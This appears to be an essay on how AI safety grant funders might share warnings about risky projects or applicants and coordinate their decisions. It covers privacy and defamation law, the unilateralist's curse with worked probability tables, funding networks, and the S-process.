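In the example of the 100 proposals, flags from two funders who had investigated separately, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would raise the chance of harm from 10 per cent to 99 per cent. If the second funder had copied the first, the chance would stay at 77 per cent. Two funders can also unknowingly borrow the same opinion, for instance by consulting the same scientist, so it helps to ask who advised them. Michael Dickens, also commenting on Linch's post, suggested as a rule of thumb deferring more in fields where most evaluators investigate independently, and investigating more in fields where most defer.

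Sometimes the other funder can't or won't explain its refusal. The new funder then knows that the project is somewhat less likely to be worthwhile, and should spend more time on its own assessment.

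## Passing on concerns about harm or character

In the opening example, four funders refused to fund the engineers' library. Two of them knew something that the fifth would have wanted to hear, one from consulting a security researcher and the other from a former employer. A funder in that position can tell the applicants, answer another funder who asks, alert several funders at once or publish its concern. Nobody asked these two, and both said nothing, as funders usually do.

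### From silence to publication

Suppose the engineers can still apply to five funders, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of approving the library. Without a warning, the chance that at least one pays is 83 per cent. If one funder drops out after a warning, the chance is still 76 per cent. If four drop out, it falls to 30 per cent. These figures are the same whether the warning is right or wrong, so warning more funders increases both the harm that a correct warning prevents and the damage that a false one does. A funder should therefore want much better evidence before alerting the whole field than before answering one colleague. A colleague who asks is also likely to be close to making the grant, so a single answer may reduce the chance of funding by more than it does in this example.

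Funders needn't tell one another about a project they rejected only because it was poor value. But Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, thought that a substantial fraction of the rejected applications she saw, though far from all, were for projects that would probably do harm. She was writing in a 2023 Facebook exchange, later reposted as *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*. Kat Woods had just announced that her organisation, Nonlinear, would show applications to a network of more than 50 funders, and Zabel feared that a harmful project would eventually find a funder willing to support it.

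Woods answered that those donors were already giving money away, and that a channel for discussing applicants would let them see one another's worries. She also doubted that anyone could be confident enough about harm to keep a project from other funders. She said that if you asked 100 informed people, you would rarely find more than half who thought a given project harmful. Two others in the exchange distrusted warnings altogether. Larissa said that in her field, movement building, the people she had heard warn most often about others' projects had since done the most harm themselves. Kerry said the argument had concentrated money in Open Philanthropy's hands, and would rather tell donors that grants can do harm and trust them to decide sensibly. That general advice wouldn't help a donor who is looking at the engineers' application and has never heard of the security researcher.

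Funders have a stronger reason to speak up when the concern is personal misconduct. A loose community has few ways to enforce basic decency, and refusing to fund someone is one of them. A grantmaker who funds someone without knowing about their record of violence or of abusing staff could reasonably feel let down by colleagues who knew and said nothing.

### Too private to publish

Linch gave several reasons why LTFF didn't publish its grounds for rejecting applicants. Its assessments sometimes contained information that it couldn't share even with other funders. Writing them up would take time, could be politically unwise and might look like bullying. Public rejections could also give the fund's subjective choices too much authority and start an information cascade, in which later decision-makers copy earlier ones. People who feared exposure might not apply. The fund already drew complaints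 for its candid remarks about projects it funded.

Yellow, the commenter quoted earlier, found these reasons sensible but pointed out that they also count against private channels. It would be unusual for a fact to be too private or unkind to publish but suitable to pass around among funders. Yellow thought that two of the problems, the undue weight given to one funder's opinion and applicants' fear of what funders say about them, arguably get worse in private.

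Yellow is right about those two. An applicant can answer a published accusation, and readers may notice that several funders are relying on the same source. Neither is likely in a private channel. The argument works less well for time and unkindness, because a short call takes less work than writing a statement fit for publication, and a remark to one colleague doesn't appear in searches for the applicant's name. But this advantage depends on a small audience, because a private channel with 50 donors in it can do nearly as much damage to an applicant as publication, and she still can't reply.

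Yellow's rule was to publish serious matters, drop most of the rest, and use private warnings only in rare borderline cases. The rule is hard to apply when a victim is willing to let a funder know what happened but doesn't want it made public.

### What to pass on

Yellow, Linch and a third commenter, Tiresias, then discussed what information funders should share with each other. All three would keep quiet about a proposal that merely fell below the funder's standard, but they disagreed about most other kinds of information.

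| Information | Yellow | Tiresias | Linch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside expert doubts the applicant's work | Let each funder judge for itself | Don't share; others can find their own experts | Share if the subject is outside the other funder's expertise |
| An earlier grant produced little | Say so publicly if the grant was large; overlook one small failure | Share if you evaluated the work yourself | Share only if the other funder can't see the work |
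| Plagiarism or faked data | Publish | Share if reasonably verified | Share |
| Vague doubts about character | Perhaps share privately, but others should judge for themselves | Don't share unless reasonably verified | Share what an investigation found, or the judgement it led to |

Linch set a much higher bar for sharing doubts about competence than for sharing doubts about character. He made an exception for experts' opinions because he doubted that other grantmakers had the time or skill to get them. In one of his invented examples, an applicant cites papers in top journals, but specialists know that those journals are easy to get into and that the best work in the field appears elsewhere. Linch said he would be sad but not too surprised to learn that he had missed something like this in one of his past grants. Tiresias objected that a second funder who accepts the first expert's opinion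 instead of consulting a different expert loses the chance to find out if the first expert was wrong.

Linch would not pass on anything the fund had learned in confidence, for example that an applicant abandoned a project because of a family tragedy. But if the funder reports the unfinished project without mentioning the tragedy, the applicant looks unreliable. It would be fairer either to ask her permission to give the reason or to leave out the unfinished project too.

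His most debatable rule is that when a source refuses to let him repeat what they said, he would still share the judgement he had formed about the applicant's character. This protects the source, but the other funder can't check the evidence and the applicant can't rebut it. The other funder can still ask how many people complained independently, roughly what kind of behaviour they described and whether anybody heard the applicant's side. The answers will often give some indication of how good the evidence is without identifying anyone.

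None of the three defended passing on a rumour that nobody had looked into.

### What the law allows

In the UK, funders' notes on applicants fall under the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the country's version of the European Union's data protection regulation. These laws cover recorded information, including opinions, about an identifiable living person, so an email calling an engineer careless contains her personal data.

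A funder needs a lawful basis for sending that email. It could ask for her consent, but would more often rely on "legitimate interests". It would then have to show that it has a genuine purpose for sharing the information, that sharing is necessary for that purpose, and that her interests don't outweigh it. The information must be accurate and limited to what the purpose requires. The law gives extra protection to allegations of crime and details of a person's health or sex life, so a funder must meet a further legal condition before passing on a report of assault or a psychiatric episode.

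The law also normally requires a funder to tell an applicant within a month if it receives personal data about her from someone else, and to say where the data came from. The funder can withhold this if telling her would seriously undermine the purpose of collecting the data, but it can't assume that this exception applies to every warning.

Applicants can ask to see the information a funder holds about them, and the funder normally has a month to reply. The funder may withhold details that would identify an informant, unless the informant agrees or disclosure would be reasonable without their agreement. A separate exemption covers confidential references for jobs, training, education, volunteering, appointments to office and the supply of services. Grants aren't on that list, so a funder would be unwise to promise a referee that the applicant will never read the reference.

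An unrecorded conversation may fall outside these rules. In *Scott v LGBT Foundation* (2020), the High Court held that the earlier Data Protection Act 1998 did not cover a purely spoken disclosure. Once a grantmaker types up notes of the conversation, the rules apply to those notes.

Defamation law applies to speech as well as writing. In England and Wales, a false statement made to just one other person can be defamatory if it causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to someone's reputation. A defendant who says the statement is true has to prove it. But a defence called qualified privilege protects honest statements, even false ones, when the speaker has a duty or interest in making them and the listener has a matching interest in hearing them.

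*Watt v Longsdon* (1930) shows that legal protection for passing on an accusation can depend on who receives it. A company director received a letter that accused a colleague abroad of immoral conduct. He showed it to the company's chairman and later to the colleague's wife. Although the accusations were unfounded, the court held that privilege protected him when he told the chairman, who had a business interest in knowing, but not when he told the wife. By analogy, a funder is probably on fairly safe ground when it answers another funder's question about an applicant, but less safe if it posts the same answer to 50 donors, most of whom have never heard of the applicant.

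Speakers lose the protection if they act maliciously, for instance by saying something they don't believe or speaking mainly to injure the person. Carelessness alone doesn't remove it. But in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords allowed a man to sue over a careless reference that a former employer had given without malice. Whether a funder owes applicants the same duty of care is uncertain.

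American law gives more freedom to people who pass on warnings. Someone who sues over speech on a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the statement was false and that the speaker was at least negligent. Public figures have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Most states also have a privilege for communications between people with a common interest. California's version expressly protects former employers who answer questions from prospective employers, if they act without malice and on credible evidence.

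The United States has no general federal law like the UK GDPR, and California's consumer privacy law doesn't cover most nonprofits. An American funder answering an American colleague therefore mainly has to consider defamation and any promises it has made to the applicant. A British funder that sends the same information to the United States must also follow the UK's rules on transferring personal data abroad.

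### Why funders keep quiet

Even where the law allows a warning, grantmakers often don't know enough to give one. A commenter on the Facebook transcript explained that grantmakers stop investigating a project once they are confident it falls below their standard, which may be long before they know whether it would do harm.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's scoring scale can illustrate this. It runs from −5 to +5, and a project needs an average of at least 2.5. After an hour's reading, a manager may believe that a project's true score lies between −3 and +2. The whole range is below the threshold, so she can refuse the project. But the range includes positive scores, so she can't honestly tell anyone that the project would do harm. With a best guess of −0.5, she would have to make the range five times narrower to rule out a positive score. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the time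 spent, as it does when averaging more measurements, that would take 25 hours.

This explains how Zabel could be right about the number of harmful applications even though funders rarely warn one another about specific ones. The same commenter said that a grantmaker might be confident after shallow reviews that about a quarter of applications would do harm, without being confident about any particular one. She can honestly give a colleague only an unresolved concern, such as "I spent an hour on this and worried that criminals could use the library, but I never checked". The colleague can then spend his own time checking.

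Warning others also brings the grantmaker little benefit, because she has already protected her own money by refusing the grant. Any further benefit goes to other funders and the public. If the applicant finds out, she gets the blame. Another commenter said that a grantmaker in this position gains nothing, while "that person might hate me". The more funders see her comments, the more likely someone is to tell the applicant.

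One proposal would relieve individual grantmakers by first sending each application to three randomly chosen funders. If all three thought the project harmful, the network would not circulate the application. The panel would block a project that 30 per cent of funders considered harmful only about 3 per cent of the time, but it would also block one that 70 per cent considered harmful only about 34 per cent of the time. Sending split votes to a second panel could stop some more of the projects that most funders consider harmful. Alternatively, every funder who reads an application could vote anonymously on whether the project would do harm, and the network could remove it once a majority against it looked likely. That might come too late, since the one funder willing to fund the project could be among the first to read the application.

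### A third party who knows who refused

Another commenter on the transcript wanted to avoid an open database of funders' opinions. The commenter particularly feared entrepreneurs who were used to taking risks and would fund projects without much thought for the harm they might do. The database would give them a convenient list of proposals, and they might ignore the attached warnings.

The commenter proposed a trusted third party who would know every proposal the participating funders had rejected. Suppose the fifth funder in the example is considering the engineers' library. It sends the engineers' names to the third party, who finds that four funders have declined the project and puts the fifth in touch with them. Because the funders talk directly, the third party doesn't need to know what any of them thinks of the engineers, and other donors never learn that the engineers applied.

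This would solve the problem of knowing whom to ask, which is serious for new donors. It would also spare funders most of the messages that a shared channel generates. But a refusal by itself is weak evidence of harm, and LTFF alone turned down about 600 applications in the year to March 2023. If the third party recorded only refusals, most enquiries would lead to a conversation about price or fit. It would work better if each funder also marked whether it had a downside concern, and the third party made introductions only when a funder had one. That mark would be sensitive, because anyone who saw it would know that some funder considered the applicant dangerous.

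A British third party would have to comply with data protection law for everyone on its list. It would normally have to tell applicants they were on it and show them their entries on request. Funders could deal with much of this by naming the service on their application forms, which would also let applicants correct mistakes.

The scheme also depends on cautious funders using it. The careless entrepreneur the commenter feared most would be the least likely to ask, so some harmful projects would still get funding.

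### Telling the applicant

If one funder persuades the engineers that the library would help criminals and they drop it, the chance that somebody pays for it falls from 83 per cent to zero, and no other funder has to hear about them. The engineers may also know something that answers the concern, such as a plan to show the attacks only to AI companies.

One proposal is for funders to say plainly in their rejection letter that they fear the project could do harm. The letter would thank the applicants for their work and urge them to consider other options. It would also introduce a specialist who handles such cases for several foundations and could explain the danger on a call. If the applicants still planned to go ahead, the specialist would help them reduce the risks. The letter might also point them to careers advice to help them find another use for their skills.

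Writing to the applicant is legally safer than telling other funders, since a statement made only to the person it concerns isn't defamation. But it takes time, and LTFF rarely had enough to give detailed feedback. A letter about harm can also lead to arguments with applicants who may have put months into their plan. And some applicants will rewrite their next application to hide the part that caused concern, so a funder that has written such a letter should be ready to answer colleagues who ask about the project.

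The approach works better for dangerous plans than for doubts about character. An engineer who learns that her planned library could be dangerous can redesign it, but if a funder tells her that a former colleague accused her of bullying, she may guess who it was. One commenter on Linch's post was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling one another things that they wouldn't tell the applicant. Sharing only what they would tell the applicant is a good default for opinions about a project, but as an absolute rule it would prevent a funder from acting on a complaint from anyone who feared retaliation.

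### The community health team

A funder can take a complaint about someone's character to people who investigate such complaints, instead of passing it on to other funders. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, has a community health team that deals with harassment, dishonesty and other misconduct. The Centre's *What does “community health” mean?* lists warning other organisations about people who have caused harm, and advising on risky projects in fields such as policy, as part of the team's work.

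The team has advised grantmakers about particular applicants. *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) lists all 19 cases of this kind that the team handled over about a year, mostly in 2021. Three involved funders. In one, a grantmaking body had heard vague reports of misconduct. Julia Wise, a member of the team, traced them to their source, found that the matter was less serious than it had sounded, and gave the funder the details with permission. In another, a project included someone who had lied significantly during a mental health episode and had publicly asked to be held accountable. Wise discussed with that person and their manager what they would do if the problems returned, and told the funder that her concerns were resolved. In the third, the team advised a funder about a grant that might have damaged reputations.

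In two of the three cases, an inquiry reassured the funder. Three cases are too few to generalise from, but a funder that repeated the vague reports without inquiring would have spread a false impression in those two.

Some of the team's influence was less formal. Linda Linsefors, commenting on the post, quoted a 2021 email in which Wise said that funders asked for her impressions of people they were considering. Wise replied that she would not reveal something told to her in confidence, such as an addiction, but would probably give a funder a general idea of how well the person suited the work. She wasn't sure that she had ever based such an answer on what the person had told her. Linsefors said she did not feel safe talking to someone who was also an evaluator, because reporting a conflict makes everyone involved look at least a little bad. If others feel the same, the team may receive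 fewer of the reports that make its advice to funders useful.

In 2023 a commenter on the team's update, *Community Health & Special Projects*, objected that some of its members also advised EA Funds. The commenter imagined a socially awkward person who makes somebody uncomfortable at an event and later loses a grant because of it. In EA Funds' experience, the team rarely commented on grants. When it did, it might report that several people had felt uncomfortable around an applicant and advise against funding them to run in-person events. A critic, however, knew of at least three cases in which the team had opposed funding for any organiser in a local community or left organisers afraid of losing their grants if they ignored its advice.

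The team sometimes acts against people who never hear the accusation. Wise described "Steve", a composite example, whom she barred from conferences without telling him why, because none of the people who had complained would let her tell him. She might also recommend against someone like him for community organising, though usually not for research or writing. She acknowledged that this is unfair if the complaints are false, and that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her view a great deal. TracingWoodgrains later commented that courts developed due process for good reason, and that a community which acts on secret accusations will repeat the injustices that led to it. In a comment on *Contact people for the EA community* (2024), by Wise, Low and Darnell, Frida Sterling complained that the team had speculated about her with members of her national group, who never contacted her, and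 that its actions had set back her work for quite some time. Catherine Low apologised and explained that the team sometimes doesn't have permission to speak to the person concerned.

Since August 2024 the team has followed the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024). Someone who reports a problem can limit the information to one staff member or let the team share it with people who need it to act. If several people report the same problem, the team may use information from those who agree to share it. It can override a reporter's wishes when someone is in serious danger (which it had done once since 2015) or when the law requires it. The policy has no separate rule for questions from funders, so a funder should expect to hear only what reporters have agreed to share.

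A funder may also get less help than the cases from 2021 suggest. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our team* says that the team took on more minor issues then. The team still advises AI safety organisations, and gives the example of a fellowship that learned of serious misconduct by one fellow towards another. In 2023 it considered investigating more concerns about people in AI safety, but acknowledged that it has fewer ways to act outside the effective altruism community, where it can't keep people out of events.

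The team's independence from funders has also become harder to maintain. According to *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, EA Funds rejoined the Centre in mid-2025. An applicant with a complaint about a manager at EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund would therefore take it to that manager's colleagues. Staff on the team hand over cases involving their friends, partners or housemates, and may seek an outside opinion on complaints about their bosses or major funders. The team's public list of conflicts doesn't include colleagues who make grants.

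## Deciding when funders disagree

Suppose the five funders in the opening example have told one another everything they know about the engineers' library. Two fear that it would help criminals, two think it isn't worth the money, and the fifth still wants to fund it. More consultation won't resolve their disagreement. Unless the five have agreed on a rule for such cases, the fifth funder can decide alone whether to go ahead.

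In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) worked out how often well-meaning people go wrong in this position and what they could do about it.

### The model

In their model, a project has a true value to the world, V, which may be negative. Each funder's estimate of V is off by a random error, and a funder pays if its estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. A single funder wrongly approves a harmful project with probability 1 − F(−V), because its error has to be big enough to lift the estimate above zero. The probability that at least one of N funders makes this mistake is 1 − F(−V)^N.

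Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates are within 1 of the true value. If V is −1, a single funder approves the project 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of five approves it is 58 per cent. That chance rises to 84 per cent if V is −0.5 and falls to 11 per cent if V is −2. More harmful projects are therefore less likely to be approved, but they do more damage if they are. The 10 per cent error rate used earlier for the library corresponds to a V of about −1.3.

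None of these funders is biased or selfish. As more of them join, their average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the project is funded, rises further above it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

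A veto creates the opposite problem. If every funder has to agree, the one with the lowest estimate of a project's value decides, and good projects go unfunded too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, and treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their argument therefore counts against letting one funder block a grant just as much as against letting one funder make it.

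### Three remedies

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people acting for the common good should become less likely to go ahead alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. It describes three ways to do this.

The first option is for funders to share facts and reasoning until they agree. This takes time, the funders may not know who else is considering the project, and people who have heard the same facts often still disagree. Sometimes the information is dangerous to share. To explain why the library would help criminals, a funder might have to describe the attacks to people who didn't know about them.

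The second remedy requires no communication. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her own estimate because she knows she will win only if everyone else's is lower. Similarly, a funder can ask what a project would be worth if every other funder had decided against it, and pay only if it still looks good. If projects are worth zero on average and their values vary about as much as funders' errors in estimating them, two funders should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require about 1. But to work out such a threshold, a funder needs a rough idea of how many others could pay and how often they are wrong. The authors doubt that most people could do the full calculation.

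The third is to keep your own opinion but let the group decide what happens, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could take a majority vote or follow an existing institution. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, because taller people aren't more optimistic about grants. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the pause held until a conference produced guidelines the following February.

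The table applies these remedies to five funders under the same assumptions about errors. It gives the chance that a project goes ahead if its true value is −1 or +1.

| How the five decide | Harmful project (−1) | Good project (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each pays if its own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One funder, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
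| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates and pay if the result is above 0 | 1% | 99% |

Averaging the funders' estimates works best, but a simple majority vote comes close. Using a higher threshold for funding also does surprisingly well for a method that requires no contact between funders, so it may suit an Anthropic employee who has money to give and doesn't know whom to ask. She could also imagine a vote, and fund the project only if she thinks most of the people able to fund it would be in favour. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but Bostrom and colleagues expect even an inaccurate guess to help somewhat.

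Deciding who should vote is harder. If only people able to pay for the project vote, nobody who might be harmed by it has a say. The paper also points out that some people can't carry out a project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never prepared for it, so excluding them tilts the vote towards enthusiasts. It suggests a reason to exclude anyone who plans to go ahead whatever the result, which is that they would influence the others without giving anything up. A funder that joins a vote on the library should therefore say beforehand whether it will accept losing.

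It is unclear whether history supports the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The original paper admits it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, treats this as a concession that history doesn't support the principle. But the original paper also suggests that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, and that if past societies were too deferential for other reasons, some recklessness may have corrected for that. The model can't show whether AI safety funders are already too deferential.

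### How many approvals to require

Funders rarely put numbers on a project's value, so approvals are easier to work with. Suppose five funders judge projects independently, and each approves 10 per cent of harmful projects and 60 per cent of good ones. They can agree in advance how many approvals a project needs.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project funded | Good project funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
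| 2 | 8% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8% |

Most of the benefit of requiring multiple approvals comes from the second one. In the earlier batch of 100 proposals, 30 were worthwhile and 10 harmful. If the five funders require two approvals instead of one, they lose 2.3 worthwhile projects on average and stop 3.3 harmful ones. Requiring a third loses another 6.9 worthwhile projects and stops only 0.7 harmful ones, which is worth it only if a typical harmful project does more than nine times as much damage as a worthwhile one does good. For most grants, then, a funder that wants to pay needs one other funder to agree independently, rather than a majority.

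Requiring all five to approve is a bad rule, because funders often say no for reasons unrelated to harm. A veto works much better if funders use it only when they fear harm. A commenter on an EA Funds update (2017) suggested that a group needs to centralise only this kind of veto. Each member could then fund whatever it liked unless another member considered it harmful.

Suppose each funder objects to 60 per cent of harmful projects and, by mistake, to 2 per cent of good ones, which are the rates used earlier for flags. If one approval is enough but any objection blocks the grant, the five funders pay for 90 per cent of good projects and fewer than 1 per cent of harmful ones. No row of the table does as well on both counts. But the result depends heavily on the error rates:

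- If funders wrongly object to 10 per cent of good projects, the share of good projects funded falls to 59 per cent.
- If they notice the danger in only 20 per cent of harmful projects, because they stop reading once they have decided not to pay, 16 per cent of harmful projects get through.
- In a group of 50 funders, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent is enough to block nearly two-thirds of good projects.

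So a veto might work for a handful of careful funders but would work badly in a large network. One commenter on the same update suggested giving each fund manager three vetoes a year, so that managers would save them for grants they thought awful. Another imagined a league of donors who could collectively block one another's gifts, perhaps with a cash deposit to stop members from quitting whenever they wanted to make a donation the others had blocked. Lightcone Commons, by contrast, gives no participant a veto.

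A funder can also have a veto that nobody agreed to give it. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 interview by Chen, Habryka predicted that Anthropic employees would discover "weird reputational management" in philanthropy, with advisers dropping grants because another funder would be angry. He named no grants, and he was planning a rival platform at the time. If he is right, those advisers are applying something like the bottom row of the table, and the donors they advise may never find out.

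### Copying the first verdict

All these figures assume that the funders judge separately. If four of them copy the first, a harmful project gets through 10 per cent of the time and a good one 60 per cent of the time, whether the rule requires one approval or five. The group still stops more harmful projects than five funders acting alone, because one funder is in effect deciding for all of them. But it does worse on both kinds of project than a majority vote among funders who judge separately. If the four copy the first funder only half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, a majority vote still lets through about 5 per cent of harmful projects instead of 1 per cent.

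Funders should therefore form their own judgements before they hear anyone else's verdict, while still sharing facts. In the library example, only one of the five funders had spoken to the security researcher, and a vote would be poorly informed if the other four had never heard the researcher's argument. They could first circulate what they have learned, then each write down a verdict and the reasons for it before comparing. At least one of them should also ask a different specialist, in case the researcher is wrong.

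Linch acknowledged that well-coordinated grantmakers might be more likely to make the same mistakes. If five grantmakers talk constantly, their decisions may reflect the judgement of only two or three.

### Fifty funders and one application

The Nonlinear Network, whose 2023 launch prompted the exchange between Claire Zabel and Kat Woods described earlier, showed each application to many more than five funders. Applicants could reuse a proposal they had written for someone else, and funders could browse the applications that matched their interests and contact applicants directly. After FTX collapsed, Nonlinear had similarly shared applications with about 30 donors, who together gave roughly $500,000. It thought that sharing applications this openly might have quadrupled the number of people who got money.

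To illustrate Zabel's worry, suppose 50 funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. At least one of them will approve it 99.5 per cent of the time. Requiring two approvals barely helps, since at least two will approve it 97 per cent of the time. The true figures would be lower because donors don't read every application and many share the same blind spots. But a network that helps four times as many applicants find money will also help fund some harmful projects.

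Woods's reply that these donors were giving anyway is only partly convincing, because an applicant who would once have reached five of them could now reach all 50. She added that seeing better proposals might improve their choices, and that a wider group might notice dangers that large funders had missed. The network would reduce harm only if those gains outweighed the extra exposure, and grantmakers often don't share their warnings.

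They also disagreed about what was left to fund. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds thought existing funders already went so far down the list that many of the projects they passed over either seemed harmful or had little upside. Woods answered that many good projects got only part of the money they needed, and that funders were bound to misjudge some of the rest. She compared judging AI safety projects to picking start-ups, where even the best investors miss a lot but at least find out later whether they were right. She took this as a reason to have more evaluators, though it is just as much a reason to distrust any one evaluator who is sure a project is safe.

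Another participant in the discussion thought there was too little time before dangerous AI arrived to worry so much about bad grants. Someone else replied that a vague or unrealistic campaign to slow AI down could create opposition that would damage better campaigns later.

The three-funder panel described earlier would take the same effort however large the network grew. But if the panel had to be unanimous to stop a project, many harmful projects would still reach the whole network, where someone would probably fund them. The panel works much better if a split vote goes to a second panel of three, which decides by majority. This would stop 84 per cent of the projects that 70 per cent of funders consider harmful, instead of 34 per cent, with an average of about five readings per application. It would also stop 16 per cent of the projects that only 30 per cent of funders consider harmful,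 instead of 3 per cent.

The person who proposed the panel argued that wrongly rejecting a project is a fairly minor error if only 51 or even 60 per cent of funders would have favoured it. This assumes that opinion is a good guide to value, which is false if the most valuable projects are also the ones that divide people.

The other proposal would have every reader rate projects anonymously and would show the running balance of ratings beside each application. Seeing the balance would encourage later readers to follow earlier ones, an effect that experimenters have tested for among scientific reviewers. Three hasty early ratings could then determine how 50 people rate a project. The network could avoid this by hiding the balance from each funder until that funder has submitted a rating.

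### Chen's case for tolerating failures

Chen doubts that funders should put much effort into stopping bad grants. In a comment on Linch's post, he distinguished two ways to think about a funder's job. A university choosing a class, or a programme that depends on its prestige, needs high average quality. An early investor in start-ups is "black swan farming", and will back 99 failures to avoid missing the one company that repays them all. He thought funding AI safety was more like investing, although he admitted that impact is much harder to measure than profit and that a high average might help with fundraising.

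Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that an investor can't lose more than the investment, whereas a grant can do far more damage than its cost. A funder might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support someone who decides on their own to publish dangerous information. Chen accepted the concern but didn't think it should count for much. He said its importance depended on how the best outcomes compare with the worst, and illustrated this with two lists of 100 projects.

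In the first list, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and 95 are worth about nothing. Funding everything yields +600. Screening that stopped all four harmful projects would gain 400, but it would be a mistake if it had more than a 40 per cent chance of also stopping the great project. In the second list, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything yields −1,000. Stopping the three harmful projects would be worthwhile even if it meant losing both great ones.

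Chen's lists can be combined with the five funders. The table shows the average total value of what they fund under each rule in two cases. In the first, each funder recognises a great project 60 per cent of the time. In the second, great projects look odd, and each funder approves them only 20 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed | First list, 60% | Second list, 60% | First list, 20% | Second list, 20% |
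|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 826 | 751 | 509 | 116 |
| 2 | 880 | 1,582 | 230 | 281 |
| 3 | 679 | 1,339 | 54 | 90 |

Requiring two approvals is best in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the damage is modest and great projects are hard to recognise, it does much worse than the best option. Chen believes these conditions hold. His intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best ones often don't look good at the start. He supported the second part with his own company, Manifold, which succeeded after two programmes turned it down. This shows that it can happen but not how often, because we wouldn't hear from companies that were turned down and then failed.

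Neither Chen nor Kaufman had data on how much harm grants do, so their disagreement is about which list is closer to reality. That probably depends on the kind of project. A stipend for a student to study how neural networks work could hardly have a value of −1,000, so one enthusiastic funder should be enough. A public campaign or a library of working attacks could plausibly do great damage, and getting a second independent approval would be a small burden by comparison. Chen said that Linch's examples had moved him slightly towards checking with LTFF and other funders more often.

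### When several funders each pay a part

In the 2017 discussion under the EA Funds update, one commenter argued that the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to donations. Publishing a secret is a single act that takes only one person, whereas a donor can give any amount and several donors can support the same project. The commenter therefore thought donors were as likely to give too little in total as too much.

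This is right in one special case. Suppose the library's harm grows in proportion to its budget, and each of five funders would pay $30,000 of the $150,000 if it approved. If each has a 10 per cent chance of approving by mistake, together they give $15,000 on average. A single funder with the same chance of error, deciding on the whole amount, would also give $15,000 on average, so dividing the decision doesn't increase the expected harm.

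But harm often doesn't grow in proportion to the budget. If $30,000 is enough to put the attacks online, one mistaken funder can cause most of the harm, and the chance of that is again 41 per cent. Funders' mistakes also can't fully cancel out, because a funder that thinks the library is harmful can withhold its own money but can't reduce what others give. If 50 funders each considered giving $30,000, an average of five would approve by mistake, which is enough to fund the whole library.

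Another commenter tried to defend the argument for coordination with a different example. Imagine one charity that everyone knows does one unit of good per dollar, and 100 others that do only a tenth as much but are hard to judge. Each donor is likely to overestimate at least one of the 100 and give to that instead. If two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth, about 84 per cent of donors make this mistake. The first commenter replied that this was the "optimizer's curse", the tendency for the best-looking option to be overrated, and that it would affect a single donor just as much. That seems correct, and the remedy is to discount uncertain estimates or pool information. Both commenters agreed that vetoes would be the wrong solution.

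Splitting a grant can protect against the curse. If the library can't start without $150,000 and no funder will pay more than half, the engineers need at least two funders, which works like a rule requiring two approvals. A funder can get the same effect by promising half the money on the condition that someone else assesses the project independently and provides the rest.

The condition about independence matters because money from several sources doesn't always reflect several judgements. In its first round, LTFF gave $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new charity supporting researchers, which had asked for $50,000. That was all the money the fund had, and the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest. Nick Beckstead, who then managed LTFF, wrote in the EA Funds update that he knew the founder and believed he could make the project work. He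 hadn't checked much whether others would fund it, because he saw himself as a natural first funder for new projects and trusted other potential supporters to choose fairly wisely. A later donor who saw three contributors listed might reasonably have counted three approvals unless they asked how many people had assessed the project.

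## Evaluating together in the S-process and Lightcone Commons

In the S-process, each evaluator states what she would fund, each funder states whose judgement to follow, and software calculates who pays for what. Funders therefore don't have to agree on a voting rule, which is difficult when they disagree about what is worth funding. SFF has run its rounds this way for years, and Lightcone Commons opened a version to other funders in July 2026.

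### How a round works

The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked evaluators for a "marginal utility function" for each application, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $100,000 for a small research group might pay its founder's salary and do a lot of good, while the fifth $100,000 might do very little.

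These estimates determine the order in which each evaluator would fund applicants. Suppose an evaluator gives a research group 10 points per dollar for its first $100,000 and 4 after that. She gives a training course 7 points per dollar up to $200,000 and a newsletter 5 points per dollar up to $100,000. If she has $300,000 to direct, the group gets $100,000 and the course gets $200,000. The next $100,000 would go to the newsletter, and anything beyond that to the research group. She can set this order without knowing how much money she will have.

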